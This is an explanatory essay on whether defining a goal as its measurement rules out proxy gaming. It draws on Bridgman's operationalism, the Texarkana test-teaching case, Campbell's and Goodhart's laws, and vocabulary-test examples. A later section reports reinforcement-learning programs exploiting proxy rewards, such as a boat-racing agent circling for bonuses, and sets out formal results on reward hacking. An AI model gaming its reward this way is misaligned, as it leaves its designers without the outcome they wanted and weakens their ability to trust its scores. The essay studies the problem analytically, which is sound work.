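# Whether defining a goal as its measurement makes proxy gaming undetectable

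## What are operational definitions and proxy gaming?

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure that measures it. Under such a definition, temperature is what a thermometer reads under stated conditions, and a patient's pain is the number the patient circles on a ten-point scale. The idea spread through physics and psychology in the 1920s and 1930s. Proxy gaming occurs when someone raises a score without bringing about what the score stood for. The two ideas come from separate literatures, and they conflict. Accusing someone of gaming a score implies that the score differs from what it was meant to measure, but an operational definition, on its strictest reading, allows no difference between the two.

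### Length as a set of operations

Operationalism goes back to Percy Williams Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work on matter under high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he worried about measurement partly because of his own experiments. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, where every existing gauge failed, so he had to devise new measures as he went. He was also responding to Einstein's work on simultaneity. Physicists before 1905 had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but Einstein asked how an observer would find out and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided this shock by attending to what they actually do when they judge two events simultaneous, and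 he wanted to prevent another one.

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, took length as his first example. One can measure a house lot by laying a rod along it, marking where the far end falls, sliding the rod forward until its near end meets the mark, and repeating. The length is the number of times the rod fits. The procedure has to account for the rod changing with temperature and sagging under gravity. But Bridgman held that once the procedure is fixed, nothing more remains to say about what length means, because "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." He meant this to apply to concepts generally. Newton had described an absolute time that flows independently of anything external. Since every actual way of measuring time is relative, Bridgman concluded that absolute time is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than saying it does not exist.

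Bridgman accepted an odd consequence of the doctrine, which is that different ways of measuring distance define different concepts. A surveyor who cannot lay a rod across a large tract of land measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. The sides of these triangles are beams of light, so the method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that its geometry is Euclidean. Bridgman called the rod's concept "tactual" and the surveyor's "optical", and said that strictly the second should have another name. Physicists use one word for both because nobody has detected a numerical difference between them. Bridgman saw this as a convenience that physicists might have to give up if better instruments found a difference. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of the doctrine in psychology,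 adds distance measured by radar, which depends on the speed of a signal, and so counts at least three concepts where ordinary speech has one. Bridgman wrote that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is "an entire different kind of thing" from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

Strict operationalism holds that a concept's meaning consists entirely of the procedure used to measure it, so different procedures define different concepts. Measuring length with a rod and with a theodolite would therefore define two concepts. L. J. Russell, reviewing Bridgman's book in 1928, pointed out that the same reasoning requires a separate "length" for each ruler, each person who uses it, and each day that person uses it. And if the concept refers to nothing beyond the operations, agreement between a ruler and triangulation means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler against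 their chest both reading 37.

An operationalist can reply that a procedure is a type of act, which many people can perform with many rulers, but then someone has to decide which differences between performances matter. Bridgman ignored small differences, such as how fast the rod moves between positions, if they didn't affect the result. By that test, measuring with a rod and measuring with a theodolite would also count as the same procedure, at least for now. Green, in *Operationism again*, thinks Russell's objection is decisive against the strict doctrine. The objection is hard to answer without accepting some notion of length apart from the measuring.

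### Working definitions in psychology

Psychologists received these ideas more warmly than physicists did, and one psychologist had already proposed something similar. In 1923, Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, published in *The New Republic*, that "intelligence is what the tests test." He carefully qualified the claim. He called the definition narrow, regretted that psychologists had borrowed an everyday word with a much broader sense, and offered the definition as a point of departure "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition." He also mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low. Nobody questioned their value to the army, he wrote, because skill and knowledge were different from intelligence as the tests test it.

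Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned the attitude into a programme. In two papers of 1935 he asked psychologists to define every concept they used, including "experience" and "sensation", by public and repeatable operations, and he promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions." In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh found from archival research that the phrase came from Boring's comments on Stevens's drafts. The psychologist Sigmund Koch later recalled that within a few years "virtually everyone in psychology" was an operationist of some kind. Verhaegh also quotes Stevens's 1946 statement of the strict doctrine, that a psychological concept means "nothing more" than the operations of observing it.

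In the laboratory, many of these psychologists took a milder approach. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats at Berkeley, operationalised hunger as time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control, but he never denied that hunger is also a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest, who has written a book on the subject, gives a more recent case in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Some people do badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which measure the influence of earlier exposure without asking anyone to recall it. Researchers inferred a separate kind of memory and called it implicit. At first they could say little about it except that priming tests detected it, so they defined it that way, while remaining free to change both the tests and the concept as they learned more. Feest argues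 that most of the early operationists also treated their definitions as tools, and that few of them believed a concept was "nothing but" what its test measures.

Green grants that this is how most psychologists proceed, but denies that it is what Bridgman proposed. High blood pressure may indicate anger, but it can also mislead. A psychologist who uses it as a working definition can discover that the blood-pressure cuff misses some angry people, while a strict operationalist who defines anger by the cuff cannot, because the cuff is then right by definition. Whoever is right about the history, this difference matters once someone has a reason to push the reading up or down.

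Bridgman ended up closer to the milder view. In 1936 he told a colleague that he had washed his hands of Stevens. Two years later he wrote that his sentence about synonymous operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He offered a looser account, in which knowing what he meant by a term is knowing the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of those conditions. He came to allow theorists any concepts they liked, as long as the theory was connected to actual operations somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, after listening to the other speakers at a 1953 symposium on his ideas, he said he had "created a Frankenstein". He added that he abhorred the word operationalism because it seemed to imply a dogma.

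The strict doctrine has few defenders left, and even its supposed founder did not consistently defend it. But a person can accept it for one concept without accepting it for all of them. For example, someone can make an identity claim, which is the claim that a single goal is nothing more than a particular score, without having any opinion about concepts such as length.

### Targets, measures and proxies

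Suppose a woman wants to get fitter, so she buys a step counter and resolves to reach 10,000 steps a day. Fitness is her *target*, which is what a person wants to bring about or know and uses to judge success. The step count is a *measure*, which is a specified procedure for producing a score, together with the score itself. The count is also a *proxy*, a measure used in place of a target that differs from it, because she guides her exercise by the count instead of by fitness.

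For some weeks the arrangement works, because walking more does make her fitter. Then one evening she is short of her number, so she clips the counter to the dog. Later she gives up swimming, which the counter does not record, and spends the hour pacing the hallway instead, which raises her count but lowers her fitness. Both are *proxy gaming*, which means raising a proxy in ways that do not advance the target, or that set it back. Gaming does not have to be deliberate. She knows what she is doing with the dog, but she may have taken up the pacing in good faith. A rising count is also not always gaming. If she starts walking to work, her fitness rises along with her count. To tell the walk from the pacing, an observer has to know something about the target as well as the count.

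Two well-known sentences describe what tends to happen to measures under this kind of pressure, and people often treat them as one. The British economist Charles Goodhart produced the first in a discussion of monetary targets at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He later called it a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Goodhart (2006) was still using it three decades later, to examine the record of the European Central Bank. The second comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a study of the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

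Strathern's "target" is the figure that people have to hit, so in the terms of the step counter example it is closer to a proxy with a reward attached. The more important difference is that Strathern refers to a "good measure", while Goodhart refers to a regularity, a pattern in the figures such as two quantities that have moved together for years. Anyone with the figures can see when that pattern breaks, and Goodhart makes no claim about whether either quantity was a faithful measure of anything. A measure is good at showing something, and if it can stop being good while still producing scores, then what it was good at showing cannot simply be the scores.

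Suppose a friend objects to the woman's use of the dog, and she answers that all she ever wanted was 10,000 on the counter. She is making an identity claim, that her goal is the same thing as its measurement. The psychologist Donald Campbell reported in 1976 that contractors in Texarkana defended teaching the answers to a test in much the same way. If the woman means what she says, her friend seems to have no grounds for objecting, because she got the number she wanted. The question is whether the friend really has no grounds and, if so, what sort of goal a person must have before anyone can catch them gaming it.

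Suppose she wanted a lower resting pulse all along, and by "resting pulse" she means only the reading a nurse takes once a month by a fixed routine. The friend can now say that the step count rose but the pulse did not fall. Her goal is a *distinct target* because it differs from the measure she is pushing up, even though another measure defines it. A strict operationalist could consistently have such a goal. Now suppose instead that she wanted to be fit in a sense that no set of measuring procedures fully captures. Her pulse and her time over a mile would both be evidence of fitness, but both could improve without her becoming fitter. That is a *non-operational target*. Every non-operational target is distinct from the step count, but so is the nurse's reading, so an argument that gaming requires a distinct target does not by itself show that it requires a non-operational one.

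## What happened in Texarkana, and what did Campbell conclude from it?

Schools in Texarkana agreed to pay a private firm according to how much its pupils' test scores rose, so the firm had a financial stake in its claim that scores and learning were the same thing. Early reports on the results were favorable, but an outside evaluator then found that the firm had been teaching pupils the answers to questions on the test.

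### A contract for test gains

The English government paid schools for examination results from 1863 to 1897, under a system called "payment by results." Martz (1974), in *A Study of the Effects of Performance Contracting in Michigan*, attributes its end to teachers who had learned to beat the examinations. American officials revived the idea in the late 1960s as performance contracting. A school district would hire a company to teach reading or mathematics and pay it according to how much the pupils improved. The teachers' union leader Albert Shanker, who opposed the practice, gave an example in his column *Performance Contracting* (1971, republished by the Albert Shanker Institute). A company might get $100 for each pupil who made a year's progress in reading within one semester, and nothing for the rest.

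Texarkana lies on the border between Texas and Arkansas. On the Texas side, more pupils had begun dropping out after the schools integrated, which people there blamed on the wide achievement gap between black and white pupils. Local officials got federal money for a five-year programme to keep pupils in school, and Dorsett Educational Systems, a company from Norman, Oklahoma, won the teaching contract for 1969–70.

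According to Martz, who draws on a case study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Dorsett taught 351 pupils in grades seven to twelve. Most of them spent an hour on reading and an hour on mathematics. Dorsett replaced textbooks with audiovisual machines and lessons that pupils worked through individually. It also tried to make its classrooms feel unlike school. They had carpets, air conditioning and office desks, the teachers wore red blazers, and the rewards for pupils included trading stamps, radios and television sets.

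The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress. Its 1973 *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* describes the payment terms. Dorsett guaranteed a minimum gain of one grade level, and its pay depended on how far it raised pupils above that. A grade level here is a test score converted into a school year. A pupil who scores the same as the average sixth-grader is at sixth-grade level, whatever grade the pupil is in.

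A gain is the difference between two test scores, so a firm can increase it by lowering the first score or raising the second. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reports rumours that some remedial programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, and that others taught only the pupils who had scored lowest. Some of the lowest scorers on any test are just having a bad day, and they will usually do better next time even without teaching.

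In Texarkana, initial reports in early 1970 indicated success. Then the outside evaluator found that Dorsett had been teaching the answers to specific items that would be on the final test. According to Martz, the final evaluation report concluded that Dorsett had exposed so many questions that nobody could establish a statistically valid gain.

The evaluators' evidence concerned why the scores had risen, and it left open how much the pupils had learned. A pupil who spent an hour a day on reading lessons may well have learned to read better, but may also have memorised some answers, so the final score could no longer show how much the pupil's reading had improved. The case still fits the definition of proxy gaming if the target was reading and mathematics, because memorising an answer raises the score without making anyone a better reader.

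### The contractors' defence

Campbell reports in half a sentence that the contractors' defence relied on a "logical-positivist, operational-definitionalist argument" that their agreed goal "was defined as improving scores on that one test". Logical positivism was a philosophical movement of the 1920s and 1930s that tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that could verify it. Campbell cites a 1971 article on the case by Robert Stake but does not quote the contractors, and the philosophical label may be Campbell's own.

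Dorsett's defence depends on the claim that the schools had agreed to the goal. The complaint was that the schools hadn't got what they wanted. Dorsett couldn't answer that by saying only that its own goal was a higher score, which it wanted because it wanted to be paid. It needed the schools to have had the same goal, and it could point to the contract as evidence that they did.

The Texarkana school board withheld $30,000, and Dorsett sued. Martz reports that the court ruled for Dorsett in March 1973 because nothing in the contract prohibited teaching to the test. The 1969–70 contract also had no provisions about evaluation or auditing, which surprised Martz because performance contracting emphasized both so heavily.

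But the ruling only decided what the contract allowed. According to Martz, the court's reason was that the contract contained no prohibition. One can accept that reason without believing that the schools cared only about the score. Similarly, a homeowner who pays a painter by the litre, and forgets to say that the paint should go on the walls, may have to pay for paint poured down the drain, but that doesn't mean the homeowner wanted to use up paint.

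The programme's purpose is evidence that they cared about something else. It was a dropout prevention programme, and Martz calls a lower dropout rate its ultimate goal. The first year may have gone well by that standard. Of the 181 pupils who met the entry criteria, 1.7 percent dropped out, compared with 12.4 percent of the 170 who did not. Both groups were in the programme, though, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without it.

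Texarkana's superintendent, Edward Trice, said that only eight of 800 potential dropouts had left in the first two years, compared with the 200 who would have left at the usual rate. His figures are hard to reconcile with the others, which imply that about 24 of the 351 pupils left in the first year alone. He was evidently counting a different group.

Whatever the true effect, the dropout rate gave the schools a target separate from test scores. They could say that they had wanted fewer dropouts and had used test scores as a proxy. Even a strict operationalist could say this, because a dropout rate is also a measure, with its own rules about who counts as having left. So the schools could answer Dorsett without appealing to any goal beyond measurement, but the answer was incomplete, since people who complained about the teaching were presumably worried about reading as well as attendance.

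### The federal experiment

While the Texarkana dispute was still going on, the early reports of success prompted the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, to run a much larger trial of performance contracting in the 1970–71 school year. It involved about 27,000 pupils, 18 school districts and six firms, and cost about $6 million. The firms taught some of the pupils, and the rest served as comparison groups. TIME magazine cited a poll in which two-thirds of school-board members wanted to try performance contracting. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, counted nearly 100 districts that had used it for reading and mathematics. They thought its future depended partly on whether people would accept test scores as the definition of educational objectives. School boards were therefore already facing a version of the question that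 the contractors' defence raised.

The OEO took a precaution against another Texarkana. Martz reports that it used one set of tests to calculate payments and another to evaluate the programme, and gave the evaluation tests first so that practice on the payment tests could not affect them. The evaluation tests served as an *audit measure*, an unrewarded measure used to check the rewarded one. A firm that taught the answers to the payment tests would raise its income without raising its pupils' evaluation scores.

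The OEO announced in 1972 that the firms had not done significantly better than ordinary schools. The GAO thought the experiment could not support a conclusion either way. Most of the pupils taught by the firms were not comparable with their control groups in starting achievement, or in race and family income. Class time varied widely between the groups. In several districts the OEO had hired the testing contractor less than two weeks before school opened, and testing conditions were sometimes poor.

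Three of the firms had settled with the OEO by 28 March 1973, and GAO found that their final payments bore "little, if any, relationship to the achievement of students". This resulted from the OEO's adjustments to the payments and was not another case of gaming. Based on the pupils' results on the tests before and after, the firms had earned on average 33 percent of the possible total. The OEO then added about $845,000 for lost teaching time. It also dropped the incentive terms for every grade in one district and for three grades in another, and reimbursed the firms' costs there instead, which added about $172,000.

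The doubt in Texarkana was whether the scores reflected learning, whereas in the federal case the payments didn't reflect the scores, and the paying agency had caused this. GAO calculated achievement from test results, so someone who defined learning as the test score could have made the same criticism. The finding shows that a government can contract for results and then pay for something else, but it doesn't show that anyone gamed the federal tests.

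### Campbell's two laws

Campbell gave a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in 1974. The paper is mainly about how to find out whether social programmes work, and Texarkana takes up one paragraph in a few pages on what goes wrong with statistics. Those pages also contain the sentence now known as Campbell's law. Campbell called it two "pessimistic laws", because it describes two kinds of damage that get worse the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions. The indicator becomes "more subject" to "corruption pressures", and it becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

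Campbell used two sets of figures from Chicago, the vote count and the census, to show that how a figure is used matters. Officials protected the vote count with elaborate safeguards and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always had reasons to tamper with them. Until shortly before he wrote, nobody had used the census figures for political decisions, so hardly anyone had bothered to tamper with those.

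Police clearance rates, the proportion of recorded crimes that police solve, show both kinds of damage. Suppose police record 100 burglaries and solve 20, a rate of 20 percent. If they leave 20 of the unsolved complaints out of the records, the rate rises to 25 percent although they have solved no more burglaries. This corrupts the indicator, and Campbell notes that it is hard to check because there is no independent record of the complaints.

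The second kind of damage comes from plea bargaining, in which a suspect pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. Campbell cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. If our town's burglar confesses to 30, the clearance rate rises from 20 percent to 50. Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed. False confessions make the clearance rate wrong, and they also mean that the courts reward criminals for claiming to have committed more crimes.

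The Soviet example is different because nobody has to lie. Several figures, such as total weight or number of items, usefully summarized a factory's output until Soviet planners made them official goals. A nail factory made only its largest nails when planners judged it by weight, and only its smallest when they judged it by number. A factory judged by the monetary value of its output would make a single product, to avoid stopping to retool. The second law clearly applies, since builders had too many of some nails and too few of others. The first law applies less obviously. The reported tonnage could be accurate, but people could no longer use it to judge how useful the factory was.

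The US military began the Vietnam body count because American and South Vietnamese commanders had been reporting enemy casualty figures that were unverifiable and implausibly high. It decided to count only bodies left on the battlefield, even though this would miss some deaths. Senior officers then started using the count to judge individual battalions, which put pressure on commanders in the field to produce high numbers. Having bodies to count became a goal in itself, alongside or in place of goals such as controlling territory. Because it was often unclear who was a guerrilla, a unit could count almost any dead person as an enemy. The count became a less valid indicator, and it also changed how units fought.

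Campbell went further and wrote that Lieutenant William Calley was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count" when he took part in the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in 1968. Campbell gives no evidence about Calley's motives, and "merely" is a strong claim because it rules out any other motive. His general point about pressure on field commanders does not depend on this claim.

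Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal" and limited his laws to "at least" the United States, although he thought the Soviet research suggested a universal problem. One of his own examples fits the laws badly. He says the American cost-of-living index already had a recognised place in government decisions, but he also lists it among the indicators that seem "relatively immune to distortion" and asks researchers to find out why. If heavy use were enough to corrupt an indicator, it should have corrupted this one. The laws make more sense as a description of a pressure that some institutions resist. Campbell hoped to copy those institutions, wanted more outside evaluators like the one in Texarkana, and assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would help.

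### What Campbell takes for granted

Campbell accepts part of the contractors' position, that people can adopt a score as their goal. He warns about what happens when "test scores become the goal of the teaching process", and he describes the body count as "a new military goal". He thinks people adopt such goals all the time and that it does harm, but he describes the harm in words that make sense only if something besides the score matters.

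One of these phrases is "intended to monitor", in the second law. An indicator that monitors a process is separate from that process, and someone had a reason to want to know about the process. Another phrase comes from his comment on Texarkana, where he writes that test scores used as goals "lose their value as indicators of educational status". The tests still produce scores, so they must lose their connection to something else, as with Strathern's "good measure". He also calls the false confessions a "miscarriage of justice" and says that Soviet factories turned out "unneeded items", and he could not have made either judgment from the clearance rate or the tonnage alone.

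For schools, Campbell identifies the target as "general competence". He thinks achievement tests may be good indicators of general school achievement when teachers are aiming at that. His account therefore requires a target distinct from the score on one test whose answers the pupils have been taught. It leaves open whether the target has to be non-operational, because he doesn't say whether a longer or better test could define general competence completely.

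Campbell also doesn't refute the contractors. He reports their argument and says that what they did was generally regarded as scandalous. Widespread disapproval may be a sign that an argument is bad, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the argument. Here it didn't even settle what counts as cheating, since Campbell adds that people were still debating whether a firm could tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such tutoring might teach both some reading and some tricks for answering that type of question. To decide how much of it to allow, a school has to know what it wants pupils to learn.

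The closest he comes to a reply is about forty pages earlier, in a discussion of common sense in science. Laboratory meters often go wrong, he says, and physicists usually find out because a reading looks odd given what they expected. In brackets, he calls it a "myth" that a meter's readings define the quantity it measures. He does not return to this remark when he discusses Texarkana. It would have been a natural place to start, since the contractors treated the test much as if its scores defined what it measured. But the remark describes what physicists do, and an operationalist could still ask why they are entitled to trust their expectations over the meter.

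## Why would gaming vanish if the goal were the measure?

The contractors in Texarkana argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on one test. Part of their reasoning is sound, because if a score is all that someone wants, raising it gives that person what they want. But it follows that if the score rises and that person still doesn't get what they wanted, they must have wanted something besides the score.

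### The argument in steps

1. Someone has gamed a score only if they raised it in a way that did not advance the target.
2. That can happen only if the score and the target can come apart, so that the score rises while the target falls, stays where it was or lags behind.
3. Nothing can come apart from itself.
4. So if the target is nothing over and above the score, which is the identity claim, nobody can game the score.
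5. But people do game scores, and other people sometimes recognise it.
6. So in those cases the identity claim is false, and the target was distinct from the score.

The target in those cases could have been another measure, like the nurse's pulse reading in the step counter example, so it does not yet follow from the six steps that no measurement could define it.

Adding that every measure can be gamed wouldn't help, because it would show only that each measure has some target distinct from it. That target could be a different measure each time, so it doesn't follow that any single target is distinct from every measure, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that one person is everyone's mother.

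Someone who makes the identity claim about a particular score can also resist the argument before the seventh step, by denying that anyone gamed the score. The contractors could agree that gaming requires a distinct target, insist that the schools had none, and conclude that nobody gamed the score. Their critics start from the premise that gaming occurred and conclude that the schools did have a distinct target. Both arguments are valid, so logic alone can't decide between them.

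How people react when they learn how a score went up can help show whether they wanted only the score. A school that did should be pleased to get it cheaply, and should ask why it paid for a year of lessons when it could have handed out the answers in an afternoon. If it feels cheated instead, that is evidence that it wanted something else, though not conclusive evidence, because it might only be annoyed at having overpaid.

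### Fifty words out of a thousand

Suppose a school wants a pupil to learn a list of 1,000 words, of which he already knows 400. Testing him on all of them would take too long, so the school picks 50 at random. He knows 20 of the 50 and scores 40 percent, which matches the share of the whole list that he knows. Then a tutor gets hold of the test and teaches him 25 of the 30 words he missed. When he retakes it, he gets 45 right and scores 90 percent, but he knows only 425 of the 1,000 words, or 42.5 percent.

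If the goal was the score on this test, the tutor has done very well, since the score has more than doubled. The score then can't be misleading, because it was never supposed to indicate anything else.

If the goal was to know the list, the pupil has made only a little progress, far less than the rise in his score suggests. The 25 words he learned did advance that goal, but he would have learned just as many if the tutor had picked them at random from the 600 he didn't know. On average, 1.25 of those words would have been on the test, which would have raised his score to 42.5 percent. Learning therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the 50-point rise. The other 47.5 points come from the tutor's choice of words, which added nothing to the pupil's knowledge of the list.

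The school might instead have wanted the pupil to have a good vocabulary in a sense that no list captures, which would include using words aptly and working out new ones from context. Then even 42.5 percent would be only an indication of how he is doing, because a pupil could memorise all 1,000 definitions without writing a better sentence. But the example gives no reason to think the school must want this. A strict operationalist who defined the goal as the score on a test of all 1,000 words would also object to the tutor, and could say how far off the 50-word score was.

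In *Measuring Up*, the testing expert Daniel Koretz (2008) uses a similar example, in which an imagined magazine chooses its interns partly by a 40-word vocabulary test. Someone stops every applicant on the way in and teaches them all 40 words. Applicants who pay attention to the lesson outscore those who know more words but listen less carefully. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the whole subject. He stresses that the test was not at fault, since the 40 words were a reasonable sample until somebody taught them.

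Koretz also mentions a test for which this kind of teaching is harmless. A teacher who wants to know whether her class has learned last week's word list can test every word on it. She isn't drawing conclusions about her pupils' general vocabularies, and she'll be happy if they get every word right.

Even when a test covers everything pupils are meant to learn, their scores are different from their knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, a pupil can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Koretz warns that training pupils to do this can make their scores exaggerate what they know, even about the material on the test. If knowledge were defined as the test score, the score couldn't exaggerate it.

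### Hackable pairs

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward is often a proxy for what the designer wants, and programs find unintended ways to earn it. In one boat-racing game, a program drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. They compare two reward functions, which are rules for assigning numbers to what a program does. One is the true reward and the other is the proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies A and B such that

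J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

In words, switching from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The 50-word test fits this definition. Policy A is a lesson that teaches the pupil 40 words picked at random from those he doesn't know. He ends up knowing 44 percent of the list and scores 44 percent on average. Policy B is the tutor's lesson, which leaves him knowing 42.5 percent and scoring 90. Switching from A to B raises his score and lowers his knowledge. If the only alternative were no lesson, the definition wouldn't count the tutor's lesson as a hack, because it would raise both his score and his knowledge.

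If the true reward and the proxy are the same function, hacking the proxy would require J(A) to be both less than and greater than J(B). This is impossible, so no reward function is hackable relative to itself.

Gaming is also impossible when the score and the goal are different functions that rank all the policies in the same order, such as the number and the percentage of words a pupil knows. So if someone looks hard for gaming and finds none, the score may be the goal, or it may be an excellent proxy for it.

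A proxy can be safe without being a copy of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. To raise the proxy, the robot has to clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which gains the owner at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

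Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 1 of true reward and 0 of proxy reward. If it cleans only the attic, on half of all days, it earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If a program can choose any policy, including random ones, then a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same reward, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction, so it still holds if the program is restricted to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies with only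 a little randomness.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which derives this theorem as a special case of a broader one, explains it geometrically. Each reward function is like a hillside on which every point is a policy. If the two hillsides don't slope in exactly the same direction at a given point, a small change to the policy there can lead up one and down the other.

With a finite set of policies, some of those steps are unavailable. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that excludes the degenerate case where the policies differ from one another in only one direction.

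The abstract of the 2022 paper states the main result more strongly than the theorem does. It says that when all policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, this would make every non-constant reward hackable relative to itself. The theorem avoids this by making an exception for equivalent rewards.

The theorem is about what could happen, so a hackable proxy might never lead a program astray. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A program learning to wash dishes probably won't discover a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, yet the existence of such a policy is enough to make the proxy and the goal a hackable pair.

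*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to how people use the term. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Average speed, for example, is a proxy for short commutes. The proxy is hackable if the policy that earns the most proxy reward earns less true reward than the base policy, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as J_true(best for proxy) < J_true(base). If the two rewards are identical, hacking is again impossible, because no policy can earn more of a reward than the one that maximizes it.

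Other formal accounts also treat the goal and the measure as separate terms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy. If the goal is the measure, the noise and the discrepancy are zero, so there is no gap between the two to study.

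The researchers built into their definitions the requirement that gaming involve both a proxy and a distinct target, so their results don't independently prove that it needs both. Still, several attempts to make the idea precise ended up needing that requirement. But the "true reward" in these models is another function that assigns numbers to policies, and it could be the score on a test of all 1,000 words. The mathematics requires a distinct target but leaves open whether a measure could define it.

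### A test that cannot be wrong

Testing experts ask whether a test has *construct validity*, that is, how well it captures the concept it is meant to measure. In 1972 the philosopher Donald Gillies argued that a strict operationalist has no reason to ask this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, a measure that completely defines a concept is automatically valid, "as a matter of convention or even tautology". If "vocabulary" means the score on the 50-word test, then the test measures vocabulary perfectly, both before and after the tutor's visit.

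Koretz helps explain why by distinguishing a test from the inferences people draw from its scores. He says only the inferences can be valid or invalid. The school infers from a score of 90 percent that the pupil knows about 900 of the 1,000 words, and this inference is badly wrong. Someone who defines vocabulary by the test infers only that a pupil who scored 90 percent scored 90 percent. That inference can't be wrong, but it gives the school no new information.

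This kind of validity isn't very useful, because anyone can give it to any test, even one that measures a pupil's shoe size, by defining a concept as whatever the test measures. The definition can't make that concept the one the school cares about. Koretz ends by advising against treating a pupil's score as a "synonym" for what the pupil has learned, which is almost the same word Bridgman had used for the relation between a concept and its operations.

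### What "undetectable" could mean

If the score really is the goal, there is no gaming to detect. A man who wants only to beat the record on a pinball machine has no further purpose that his score could misrepresent, so nobody is overlooking anything when he beats it with an ugly technique. Calling gaming "undetectable" in such cases is misleading, because it suggests that gaming still happens but nobody can see it.

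Alternatively, someone may have only redefined a word. Suppose the school announces that "vocabulary" now means the score on the 50-word test, and reports that the pupil's vocabulary has more than doubled. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson called this kind of move a persuasive definition. In the passage quoted in *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, he says that such a definition changes what a word describes while leaving its emotional force much the same. The pupil's parents are pleased by the report because they still understand "vocabulary" in its old sense. They wanted their son to understand what he reads, and they still want that after the announcement.

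In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to deal with arguments that are only about the use of words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Here the parents can stop using "vocabulary" and ask how many of the 1,000 words their son knows. He knows 425, up from 400 before the tutor came. The gaming is as easy to detect as it was before, although the parents need more words to describe it.

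The contractors' defence faces the same difficulty, since a contract can settle what the parties will call achievement without changing what the schools wanted.

A person may also start with a richer goal and come to care only about the score. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the wider phenomenon value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a number supplied by an institution, and that version comes to dominate their decisions.

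Nguyen contrasts this with the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel stronger and less clumsy might count steps for a few months, then check whether it is working and change the plan if it isn't. A person who now cares only about steps has no reason to check. If pacing the hallway is making them less fit, a friend can see that they are gaming the count relative to their old goal, even though they are doing well by their new one. They and the friend may agree on every fact about steps and fitness and still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

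Nguyen also describes a milder case, application capture. An academic still says, and sincerely believes, that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges how her work is going by her citations. She would reject the identity claim. So by her own account of her goal, she could be gaming the citation count without knowing it. The gaming would be real but undetected, because she has stopped checking for it. It would still be detectable, because she could start checking again.

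### Scorer's discretion and fair bets

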